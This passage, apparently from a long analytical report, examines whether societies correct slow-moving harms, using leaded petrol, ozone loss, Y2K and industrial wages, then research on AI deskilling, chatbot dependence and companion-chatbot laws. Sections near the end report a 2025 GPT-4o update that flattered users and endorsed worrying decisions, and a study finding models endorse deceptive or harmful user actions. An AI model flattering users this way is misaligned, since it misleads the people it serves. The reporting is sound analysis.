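The adaptation view is right about a particular harm only if someone compares the harm with a fixed standard and people with the power to act listen. The harm must also grow slowly enough for them to finish the correction in time, which in the model means that r is less than (T − D)/L. It must not speed up too much after the alarm, and people must not let the correction take too long or keep moving the limit. The view explains why people are calm only if they also have some reason to believe that these conditions will be met.

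The boiling-frog view is right only if three conditions hold. First, either the harm grows too slowly to set off the alarms that people act on, or people see it and keep accepting one more step, so the view can be right even if some people are paying attention. Second, the harm can do serious damage before something else stops it. A harm that levelled off at 5 units by itself would do little damage even if nobody ever noticed. Third, people are calmer than their evidence justifies.

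## How past slow-moving harms were handled

If societies usually correct slow harms in time, people have good reason to worry less about them. History can help test whether they do, but the record is hard to judge because people disagree about what counts as a correction, and prevented disasters leave little evidence.

### Adams's law

Scott Adams, the creator of *Dilbert*, proposed that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow disaster it can see coming, and called this the "law of slow-moving disasters". He gave four examples. Thomas Malthus predicted that population would outgrow the food supply, but farming improved. When Adams was a child, people expected a nuclear war that never came. Forecasters expected oil to run out, but drillers kept finding new ways to extract it. Others expected government debt to ruin the American economy, but when Adams was writing, the deficit was shrinking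 and the stock market was rising.

Only food and oil fit the law well. Nuclear war would be sudden, and the world has come close to it several times, so luck may be part of the reason it has been avoided. The debt example confuses debt with the deficit, because debt keeps growing as long as there is any deficit. Adams has also applied this reasoning to climate change. *The Future?*, published by the American advocacy group FreedomWorks, quotes him as arguing that human resourcefulness had prevented every other predicted global doom.

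Critics have cited smoking and the transatlantic slave trade as counterexamples. Researchers firmly linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, yet the American death rate from lung cancer kept rising until about 1990, and tobacco still kills millions a year worldwide. A defender of the law replied that rich countries had cut smoking within a few decades and that poorer ones would probably follow. One critic thought deaths should have peaked everywhere by 2000 at the latest, since rich countries had by then shown how to reduce them.

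The argument about slavery was similar. British abolitionists founded a national society in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade 20 years later, which the defender thought was about as prompt as anyone could expect. But by then ships had been carrying captives across the Atlantic for more than 250 years, and the traders had known about the harm from the start.

The law is false if "seeing" and "avoiding" a disaster have their ordinary meanings. It fits these cases only if "seeing" a disaster means that reformers have organised against it, and "avoiding" it means stopping it eventually, however many people have died. Hardly anything could count against the law if the words are defined that way.

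### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert's claim is weaker and easier to defend. In 2016 he argued that people tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent a foreseen disaster, so their predictions are too pessimistic. His examples include Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to prevent a bloody revolution, and predictions about environmental collapse, resource shortages and the year 2000 software fault.

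Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction states what the speaker expects to happen, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. If an engineer says that a town's reservoir will be empty by August, and the town responds by rationing water so that the reservoir stays half full, her statement was a bad prediction but may have been an excellent warning.

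He accepts that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and that other considerations could make people too optimistic overall. He also recognises the opposite error of expecting action that never comes. He thinks sleepwalking is more likely when nobody sees the disaster in time, or when people see it but can't act. He guesses that forecasters don't distinguish enough between these situations and safer ones, so they sometimes expect too little sleepwalking and more often too much.

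This is plausible, but a list of warnings that proved wrong can't establish it, because one could also list warnings that came true. A proper test would need a representative sample of warnings, and leaded petrol, the ozone layer and the year 2000 fault are too few and too famous to be one. But their dates are well known, so they can show how long correction took and what people lost in the meantime.

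### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Lead was already known to be poisonous, and public health scientists raised concerns in 1922. Leaded gasoline went on sale in Ohio in February 1923.

The first victims of leaded petrol were factory workers who handled the concentrated additive. Five of them died at a refinery in New Jersey in October 1924, and New York City banned the fuel within days. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while the US Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate. That year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the general public would be poisoned too gradually for anyone to notice. He thought almost everybody would be using the fuel by the time the government recognised the danger.

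The committee had about seven months. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline, but it warned that wider use might cause slow damage that its short study could not have detected, and it recommended further research. Sales resumed. For the next four decades, most of the research came from scientists paid by the lead and car industries, above all Robert Kehoe. The committee's error was the opposite of Schubert's. It reasonably expected independent experts to monitor the effects, but most of them did not.

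Kehoe's work also shows how a shifting baseline can mislead scientists. He found lead in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic and concluded that some lead was natural and harmless, but the villagers were eating from lead-glazed pottery. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson pointed out that a typical level of lead is not the same as a natural one, and estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests.

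The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered the first reductions of lead in petrol in 1973, half a century after sales of leaded petrol began. Refiners had removed most of the lead by 1986, and a full ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. This was partly luck, because carmakers had started fitting catalytic converters to reduce smog, and lead ruins them, so new cars needed unleaded fuel anyway. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

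The harm done in the meantime was large. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead in early childhood, mostly from leaded petrol. They put the average loss at 2.6 IQ points across the population and nearly 6 points for people born in the late 1960s. They had to infer exposure before the 1970s from petrol sales, so the figures are rough. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection mostly of warnings nobody acted on, includes a chapter on leaded petrol that Needleman co-wrote.

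Leaded petrol comes close to a direct comparison of sudden and slow harm from the same substance. The sudden deaths of five workers led to a local ban within days and a national inquiry within months, while slow damage to tens of millions of children continued for fifty years. That supports the boiling-frog view, though speed wasn't the only difference. The workers had plainly been poisoned, but nobody could show that leaded petrol had lowered a particular child's IQ by three points.

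### The ozone layer

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Although nobody had yet measured any loss, many Americans stopped buying spray cans. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

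In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40%. They could detect the drop because the station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s. A NASA satellite had recorded the same losses, but the processing software had flagged the lowest readings as possible errors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and tightened it in 1990 and 1992. Rich countries stopped producing nearly all CFCs by 1996.

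The 1987 treaty to limit CFCs came 13 years after the first warning and only two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Even so, some of the harm is still to come, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and skin cancers develop long after the exposure that causes them. Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated in 1996 that skin cancer rates would have doubled by 2100 under the original treaty, and would still be almost 10% higher at their peak, around 2060, under the tightened version. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

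Ozone loss was only partly a slow harm. Manufacturers had been releasing CFCs for about fifty years, but the hole opened in roughly a decade. In *Blindsided by Change*, a paper on slow environmental threats, Olson and Rejeski (2017) contrast ozone loss with those threats because it "emerged fairly rapidly". They also think governments acted quickly partly because satellite images showed a growing hole. If Olson and Rejeski are right about the images, the case resembles the experiment with the frozen lake, in which people took a change more seriously when it looked abrupt.

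Records from before the damage also made a difference. The scientists at Halley compared each year's ozone readings with a fixed baseline from before the decline. Nobody had such a baseline for lead levels until Patterson worked one out, because everyone Kehoe could test had already been exposed.

### The year 2000 software fault

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many programs would have read 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Robert Bemer warned about this in print in 1971. Few managers took an interest until the mid-1990s, after the consultant Peter de Jager published the article "Doomsday 2000" in 1993. By then, some programs had already failed because they handled contracts with payments due after 1999. Companies could see from those early failures that the problem was real while the damage was still small.

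Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing code affected by the Year 2000 bug. Estimates of the worldwide cost start at about $300 billion, and the US Department of Commerce put the American share at roughly $100 billion. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though the United States lost data from some spy satellites for a few days. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May 2000 and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome.

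Whether the spending on Y2K repairs prevented a disaster is still disputed. Resilience's *Peak Oil and the Curse of Cassandra* says that the people who predicted catastrophe prevented it by frightening everyone else so successfully. The economist John Quiggin has objected that countries that started late and spent little also had few problems, which suggests that much of the work was unnecessary. But the late starters relied less on old computers, and they could install software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers. The Y2K fault was probably a real danger that people overspent on, though no one can say by how much.

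The Y2K bug is weak evidence about how people handle gradual harms. The damage would have come all at once, on a date everybody knew. A company that ignored the fault also stood to lose its own money, since it might no longer be able to send correct bills. Leaded petrol, by contrast, had no deadline, and the companies that sold it didn't bear the harm it caused.

### Wages in early industrial Britain

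Slow adjustment can eventually succeed but come too late for the people who needed it. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

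Across the whole period wages very nearly caught up. They multiplied by 1.12 × 2.23 = 2.5, and output per worker by 1.46 × 1.90 = 2.8. Someone who compared only 1780 with 1900 would see a society that had adapted well to machines. But a weaver who started work at 15 in 1800 was 55 when the pause ended. If wages had kept pace with output until then, they would have been 30% higher in 1840. (The size of the gap is disputed. Gregory Clark's wage estimates show faster growth in the early nineteenth century.)

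People did raise the alarm. Textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, and Parliament responded by making this a capital offence. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo, who had earlier thought that machines benefited everyone, conceded that they could harm workers. Later laws limited working hours in factories but didn't raise wages. On Allen's account, new technology had made capital scarce and profits high, and the pause ended when owners had reinvested enough of those profits for wages to rise with productivity. If he is right, people's concern did little to bring about the correction, which took two generations.

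| Harm | First warning | General recognition | Effective response | Harm suffered meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaded petrol (United States) | 1922 | About 1965–1979 | 1973–1996 | Average loss of 2.6 IQ points among Americans alive in 2015 |
| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1985 | 1987–1996 | Skin cancer rates almost 10% higher at their peak, around 2060 |
| Year 2000 fault | 1971 | About 1993–1996 | 1996–1999 | Scattered failures and a repair bill of at least $300 billion |
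| Low wages (Britain) | 1810s | 1840s | Wages rose from about 1840 without a policy aimed at them | Wages in 1840 about 23% below the level that would have matched output |

In all four cases somebody noticed the problem and it eventually improved, which fits the adaptation view. But in at least two of them people suffered serious and lasting harm. With lead, the delay came more from how people treated the warnings than from a lack of them.

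### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's collection, Hansen and Tickner compiled a larger sample to study a different question: how often governments regulate risks that turn out not to exist. The editors of an earlier volume had asked industry representatives for examples but received no suitable ones, so Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

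To count as a real false alarm, a case had to pass two tests. Regulators must have acted to reduce the risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there. The chapter lists every case with its verdict:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones |
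| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Olson and Rejeski describe the result very differently. They call the 88 cases "slow-moving environmental problems" and say that 84 were clear policy failures, in which inaction let the problem get worse for years or decades. They repeat the "slow-moving" description in *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy* (2018). If this were right, societies would have failed to correct 95% of slow harms, which would be powerful evidence against the adaptation view.

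That misreads the figure of 84, which counts the cases that were not false alarms. For 32 of them, nobody yet knows whether there was any harm to correct. Many of the 88 cases were not slow, such as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a cholera outbreak in Peru and benzene in bottled water. Acid rain and ozone loss are on the list, though Olson and Rejeski themselves say that these emerged quickly. Some of the cases also prompted action. American regulators lowered the permitted amount of nitrites, and producers had removed nearly all measurable traces of the suspected carcinogens from bacon within a year of the start of a monitoring programme.

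The review can show only how often warnings are wrong, and only roughly. It counted a warning as a false alarm if regulators had acted on it and it proved groundless, and only 4 of the 88 (5%) passed both tests. This leaves out groundless alarms that nobody acted on, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 unclear cases were also groundless, the share would be 47 out of 88, or 53%. However, the list came largely from critics of regulation, so it should contain more false alarms than a random set of warnings would.

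The verdicts are open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the journal article on which the chapter is based used criteria that counted highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

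They also argue that false alarms do less damage than missed warnings, because people can catch unnecessary regulation quickly. The 1976 swine flu programme partly supports this. After a new strain infected soldiers at an army base and killed one, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and some died as a result. The epidemic never came, which was clear as soon as the flu season ended. Correction took much longer with saccharin. The United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and dropped the requirement only in 2000.

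None of this measures how often societies correct slow harms. Ozone loss and global warming both appear on the list as real risks, although governments have largely dealt with the causes of ozone loss but not those of global warming. A study of correction would have to choose slow harms without regard to how they ended, then measure how long each took to correct and how much damage it did.

### Why successes and failures are hard to count

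One obstacle, even for a careful study of this kind, is that an averted disaster looks like a false alarm. The critics whose books supplied the list of 88 included ozone loss and acid rain among their examples of needless fear. People acted on both and prevented the worst damage, so a reader decades later may not see why anyone was worried. The year 2000 computer fault is an even clearer case, because the morning of 1 January would have been uneventful whether the repairs worked or were unnecessary.

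The second obstacle is that a count of past harms leaves out any that nobody has noticed. A historian listing past scares in 1960 might well have called leaded petrol a false alarm. An expert committee had cleared it, the leading specialist thought it safe, and drivers were not visibly falling ill. There may be harms like this today, and nobody can say how many.

The two obstacles distort the record in opposite directions. In a hypothetical set of 100 slow dangers, people never notice 40, which do their full damage. They notice the other 60 and correct 50, but they correct 30 of these so early that historians later mistake them for false alarms. A historian would then know of 30 real dangers, 20 of which people corrected, and would report a success rate of 67%. That is lower than the true rate for dangers people noticed (50 out of 60, or 83%) but higher than the true rate for all 100 (50%).

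The pessimist's complaint matters more for the question of bias. The adaptation view depends on the success rate for all slow harms, noticed or not. Adams's law covers only disasters that people can see coming, so it leaves out the harms that are hardest to notice because they are slow.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

People's expectations can also change the outcome. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, describes how governments may act to make a disaster unlikely if forecasters say it is likely, but may relax if forecasters say it is unlikely. The essay suggests that climate scientists often sound gloomier in the media than in their papers because a forecast that allowed for the public's response might weaken that response.

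A reader replied that an accurate forecast is usually still possible. Suppose that when experts announce a probability p of disaster, the true probability becomes

0.9 − 0.8p.

If forecasters announce 90%, the true probability drops to 18%, and if they announce 10%, it rises to 82%. But if they announce 50%, the true probability is also 50%, so the forecast is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. No forecast can be correct in this way when reactions are all-or-nothing, for example if governments do nothing unless the announced probability reaches 50%, and then act forcefully enough to cut the true probability from 90% to 10%.

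The essay's remedy is conditional forecasts, such as "90% if nobody acts and 10% if governments do". These separate the warning from the prediction, and they don't become wrong when people act on the warning. They would also help settle arguments about sleepwalk bias, because critics could no longer treat a warning that worked as a failed prediction.

General confidence that society will adapt can weaken the concern that leads people to fix problems, just as an announcement that disaster is unlikely can. Past successes can feed this confidence. People cite the quiet start to the year 2000 as a reason not to worry about climate change, but it was quiet partly because many people were worried enough about the Y2K bug to fix computer systems in advance.

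This circularity doesn't refute the adaptation view. As with the 50% forecast, some moderate level of confidence may prove accurate even after people have acted on it. Some corrections also need little alarm. High prices encouraged drillers to find more oil, and British wages rose because owners reinvested their profits. But prices do little to correct a harm that falls on people other than those causing it, as the harm from lead did, and then somebody has to be worried enough to act.

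The effect of confidence also depends on who is confident. Experts' confidence in leaded petrol helped keep it on sale for decades, while a driver in 1960 who trusted them made almost no difference. Public alarm can matter too, as when Americans gave up spray cans before any ban. Scientists at Halley Bay found the ozone hole only because their predecessors had started measuring ozone in the 1950s and funders kept paying for the measurements. If those funders had trusted that slow dangers get dealt with, they could easily have spent the money elsewhere.

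## Slow harms from AI use and the corrections so far

Leaded petrol took half a century to correct, but chatbots have been in wide use only since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nobody has a long record of the slow harms they cause. Researchers have measured what happens to people minutes, weeks or months after they start relying on AI. Most of the effects they found are small or uncertain. Companies, lawmakers and schools have begun to respond but have seldom checked whether their responses reduce the harm.

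### Fractions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether brief AI help leaves people worse at working alone. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Two of the researchers, Grace Liu and Rachit Dubey, had also worked on the frozen-lake experiments.

The researchers began with 354 people and 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. About half the people had a chatbot in a sidebar that already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. People who had lost the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. Because wrong answers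 carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

The 17-point gap in correct answers is probably too large, because the researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People who were bad at fractions usually failed this test if they worked alone, but they could pass it by copying from the chatbot. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI (26%) and only 6 of the 191 people with it (3%). Suppose we put everyone back and assume that the excluded people would have solved none of the last three problems. The solve rates are then

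0.74 × 120/163 ≈ 0.54 without AI and 0.57 × 185/191 ≈ 0.55 with it,

and the gap disappears. The assumption is harsh, but it shows that this experiment can't establish on its own that AI help did any damage.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people. This time they gave everyone three easy problems before the chatbot appeared and used those to decide whom to exclude, which removed about 12% of each group. People who had been given the chatbot then solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.019), but it amounts to only one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

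Even this smaller gap may not mean anyone lost an ability. People without the chatbot got more practice, and one of the three final problems was identical to an earlier one. Someone who had worked it out, or had got it wrong and studied the solution, had an advantage over someone who had copied the answer. The chatbot users may also have resented losing a useful tool. The researchers tried to allow for this by giving the comparison group a sidebar and taking it away at the same point, but the sidebar contained only three worked examples that people had already seen.

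Missed practice is a weaker explanation for the results of the reading experiment. In it, 201 people answered eight multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts. Some had a chatbot for the first five questions, and everyone worked alone on the last three. On those three, people who had been given the chatbot got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that quickly. Five questions can hardly teach an adult to read better, so a drop in effort seems more likely. But this was the smallest of the three experiments, and the true difference in accuracy could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

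### Asking for answers or for hints

After the fractions experiment was repeated, people with access to the chatbot reported how they had used it. The pre-experiment solve rates in this table are calculated from the changes that Liu and colleagues report.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Solved before | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
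| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Had access but did not use it | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Had no chatbot | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

The damage seems confined to people who asked the chatbot for answers, but they chose to use it that way, so their results may be due more to who they were than to the chatbot. People who ignored the chatbot did much better than people who never had one. An unused chatbot can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less motivated, a difference that three easy problems were too crude to detect. The researchers accept that these comparisons don't prove cause and effect.

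Better evidence comes from an experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students who had practised without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers, and scored about the same as those who had practised without AI. The students didn't choose which version they got, so the difference probably came from the design. Few other studies have shown that a particular change prevents a measured harm from AI use, though schools and companies still have to adopt this one.

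### From fifteen minutes to several years

Liu and colleagues warn that if long-term AI use wears away people's persistence, the effects will build up over years and be hard to reverse by the time anyone notices them. They compare this to the boiling frog, because "each incremental act feels costless" until the total is overwhelming. The warning goes far beyond their data. Their sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and they tested people immediately afterwards. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows or shrinks with daily use.

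A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each day of AI help lowers a person's unaided solve rate by 6 points, and that a fraction k of the accumulated loss survives until the next day. The total loss then approaches

6 / (1 − k) points.

If the loss disappears overnight (k = 0), it never exceeds 6 points. If half of it carries over to the next day, the total approaches 12 points, and if 90% does, 60 points. The experiments give an estimate of the 6 points but not of k, so we can't tell from them whether the loss is a brief lapse of effort or a serious gradual harm.

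The researchers suggest two reasons the loss might persist. Someone who gets answers in seconds may come to expect every task to be that quick, a shifting baseline for effort that would make unaided work feel harder and the chatbot more tempting. People who never struggle with a problem may also fail to learn what they are capable of. Both explanations are plausible, but a baseline that shifts within 15 minutes might also shift back quickly.

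People who learn less because they used AI can still be behind weeks later. André Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the answers right, compared with 68.5% for the others. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, and those who had AI help scored 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who didn't. In both experiments, people who used AI learned less than they otherwise would have. To show that people also lose skills they already have, researchers need to follow experts.

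### The Polish doctors and their critics

The Polish colonoscopy study is still the main evidence that experts can lose a skill by using AI. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma in colonoscopies done without AI were 31% lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, so unfamiliarity with the software is an unlikely cause. They told The Hospitalist that they had expected only a small effect and assumed experienced doctors would be less affected, so if the result is right, even specialists who were looking for this harm underestimated it.

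A few doctors account for most of the drop in the unaided detection rate. Among the five women in the study, the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen by about 2 points instead of 6. There is no obvious reason why software should harm women's skills more than men's. The pattern could also have appeared because a few doctors had an unusually successful autumn before the software arrived.

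It is also unclear whether patients were worse off. Per examination, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to turn into cancer, after the change as before it (0.063 and 0.062). They found cancer in 6 of 795 patients before and 8 of 648 after. These results are reassuring, but there were too few cases to rule out a modest harm.

Margaret Zhou, a Stanford gastroenterologist, points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Doctors who take less time may find fewer growths. The centres were handling almost twice as many patients by then, so the doctors may have been hurrying, which could have lowered their detection rate without any loss of skill. Zhou also notes that the overall unaided detection rate of 25.7% was well below the American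 target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

Other critics accept that the fall occurred but doubt that it was harmful. In a letter to the journal, Davy van de Sande and colleagues called it "skill reallocation". When software reliably marks suspicious spots, they argued, doctors may put less effort into scanning for them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They considered this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

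As the first section showed, doctors did no better with the software than they had before it arrived, which suggests that reallocation wasn't helping. The steady number of advanced adenomas fits reallocation somewhat better, since doctors may have kept finding the growths that mattered most. But it also fits the simpler explanation that large growths are easier to see.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and said that researchers still need to find out whether the effect is real. A year later, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of new detection methods, called the research on deskilling inconsistent.

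### Does the skill come back?

The Norwegian trial described in the first section found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using the software. (Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, so the disagreement isn't between rival teams.) But Pedersen and colleagues didn't measure how the doctors performed without the software during the months they were using it, so nobody can tell whether their skill declined and recovered or never declined.

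The experienced doctors may not have relied on the software, in which case they had little reason to lose skill by using it. Their rate was 28.3% before they had it and 26.7% while they used it, so it brought them no visible benefit. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

A moderate lasting loss is also possible. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the period after the software with the period before it was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end of that interval, a starting rate of 28.3% would fall to about 23%. A lasting fall of six points is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a fall of four or five.

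The trial raises a different worry about beginners, which is that the software may slow their learning. Seven less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Some of these doctors did few examinations in the last period, and once the researchers allowed for which doctor had done each examination, the rates before and after were almost the same (odds ratio 1.03). But the trial took well over a year for a typical beginner, who would ideally improve in that time, so a flat rate could conceal slower learning. The trial had no group of beginners who never used the software, so it can't show whether the software had this effect.

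Taishi Okumura and colleagues came closer to measuring unaided skill during long-term use. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), they followed 53 endoscopists through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some done with the software and some without. In examinations without it, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. This is the strongest evidence against a steady decline, because it covers years of continued use. But doctors may improve with experience anyway, and no comparison group worked entirely without AI, so the study can rule out a large loss more easily than slower improvement.

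Medical societies have started to respond before the science is settled. Europe's endoscopy society has issued a curriculum for using AI safely. It is doubtful that teaching alone will help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommended that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software turned off. The audits would serve as the level alarm described earlier, and the practice would be a way to respond to it. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots, and since 2013 the American aviation regulator has encouraged pilots to practise flying by hand. In endoscopy, nobody has yet shown that such practice preserves or restores skill.

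### Emotional dependence

The possible harm from companion chatbots is harder to define because they also comfort people. Li and colleagues mention research in which people who used an AI companion for a week felt less lonely shortly after using it. But months of such comfort might replace friendships or leave people unable to cope without the chatbot.

In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week randomized trial in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some people typed, while others spoke to a version with either a neutral or an expressive voice. The researchers also varied whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

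The assigned voice and topic made little clear difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so someone whose friendships were falling apart during those four weeks might have turned to the chatbot as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbot use made people lonelier on average. The results are a reason for concern about heavy users, though four weeks is a short time to look for a slow harm.

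Serious attachment seems to be rare as a share of users but common in absolute numbers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people.

OpenAI also reported that an update had cut by about 80% the share of ChatGPT's replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance. This is some evidence of a correction, but the company evaluated its own product, and it measured the chatbot's replies without reporting whether attached users became less dependent.

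### A flattering update withdrawn within days

The fastest correction so far addressed flattery. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and endorsing worrying decisions. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and about two more to correct it.

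This shows that a company can reverse a harmful change quickly, but it is little evidence about slow harms. The update changed the model's behaviour overnight, so anyone could compare its replies with last week's. Users did so in public, and the company could easily restore the old version. If the model had become slightly more flattering each month, people would not have seen such a clear difference.

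OpenAI's own checks also failed. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. A few expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company later admitted that none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery, although researchers had been documenting the tendency for years. User approval was a poor way to detect the problem because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases.

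Withdrawing the update removed an extreme case of flattery, but the ordinary level remained. In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming others. In their experiments, flattering replies made people surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make up. People nevertheless rated these replies as better and trusted the models more, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave the harm uncorrected.

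OpenAI met this resistance in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Some of the people who depended most on the product fought to keep it, which complicates the adaptation view that people can undo a harmful change once they recognise it.

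### Laws on companion chatbots

Regulators noticed the risks of companion chatbots early. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing the danger to children and emotionally fragile people. The deaths of teenagers were the turning point in the United States. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT before his death sued OpenAI.

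New York passed the first American law on companion chatbots in 2025, and it took effect that November. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. A similar California law, which took effect in January 2026, adds protections for children, including reminders every three hours to take a break. Character.AI went further in November 2025 by ending open-ended conversations for users under 18.

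These rules mostly address the acute danger of suicide. A reminder every three hours does not help someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening and gradually stops seeing friends. An early draft of the Californian law would have addressed this slower harm more directly by restricting unpredictable rewards and other features that keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision before passing the law.

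There is little evidence yet of what the laws achieve. California requires operators to report each year on how often they refer users to crisis services, but the first reports are not due until July 2027. They won't measure loneliness or dependence, so they won't show whether heavy users become less attached to their chatbots.

### Exams without AI

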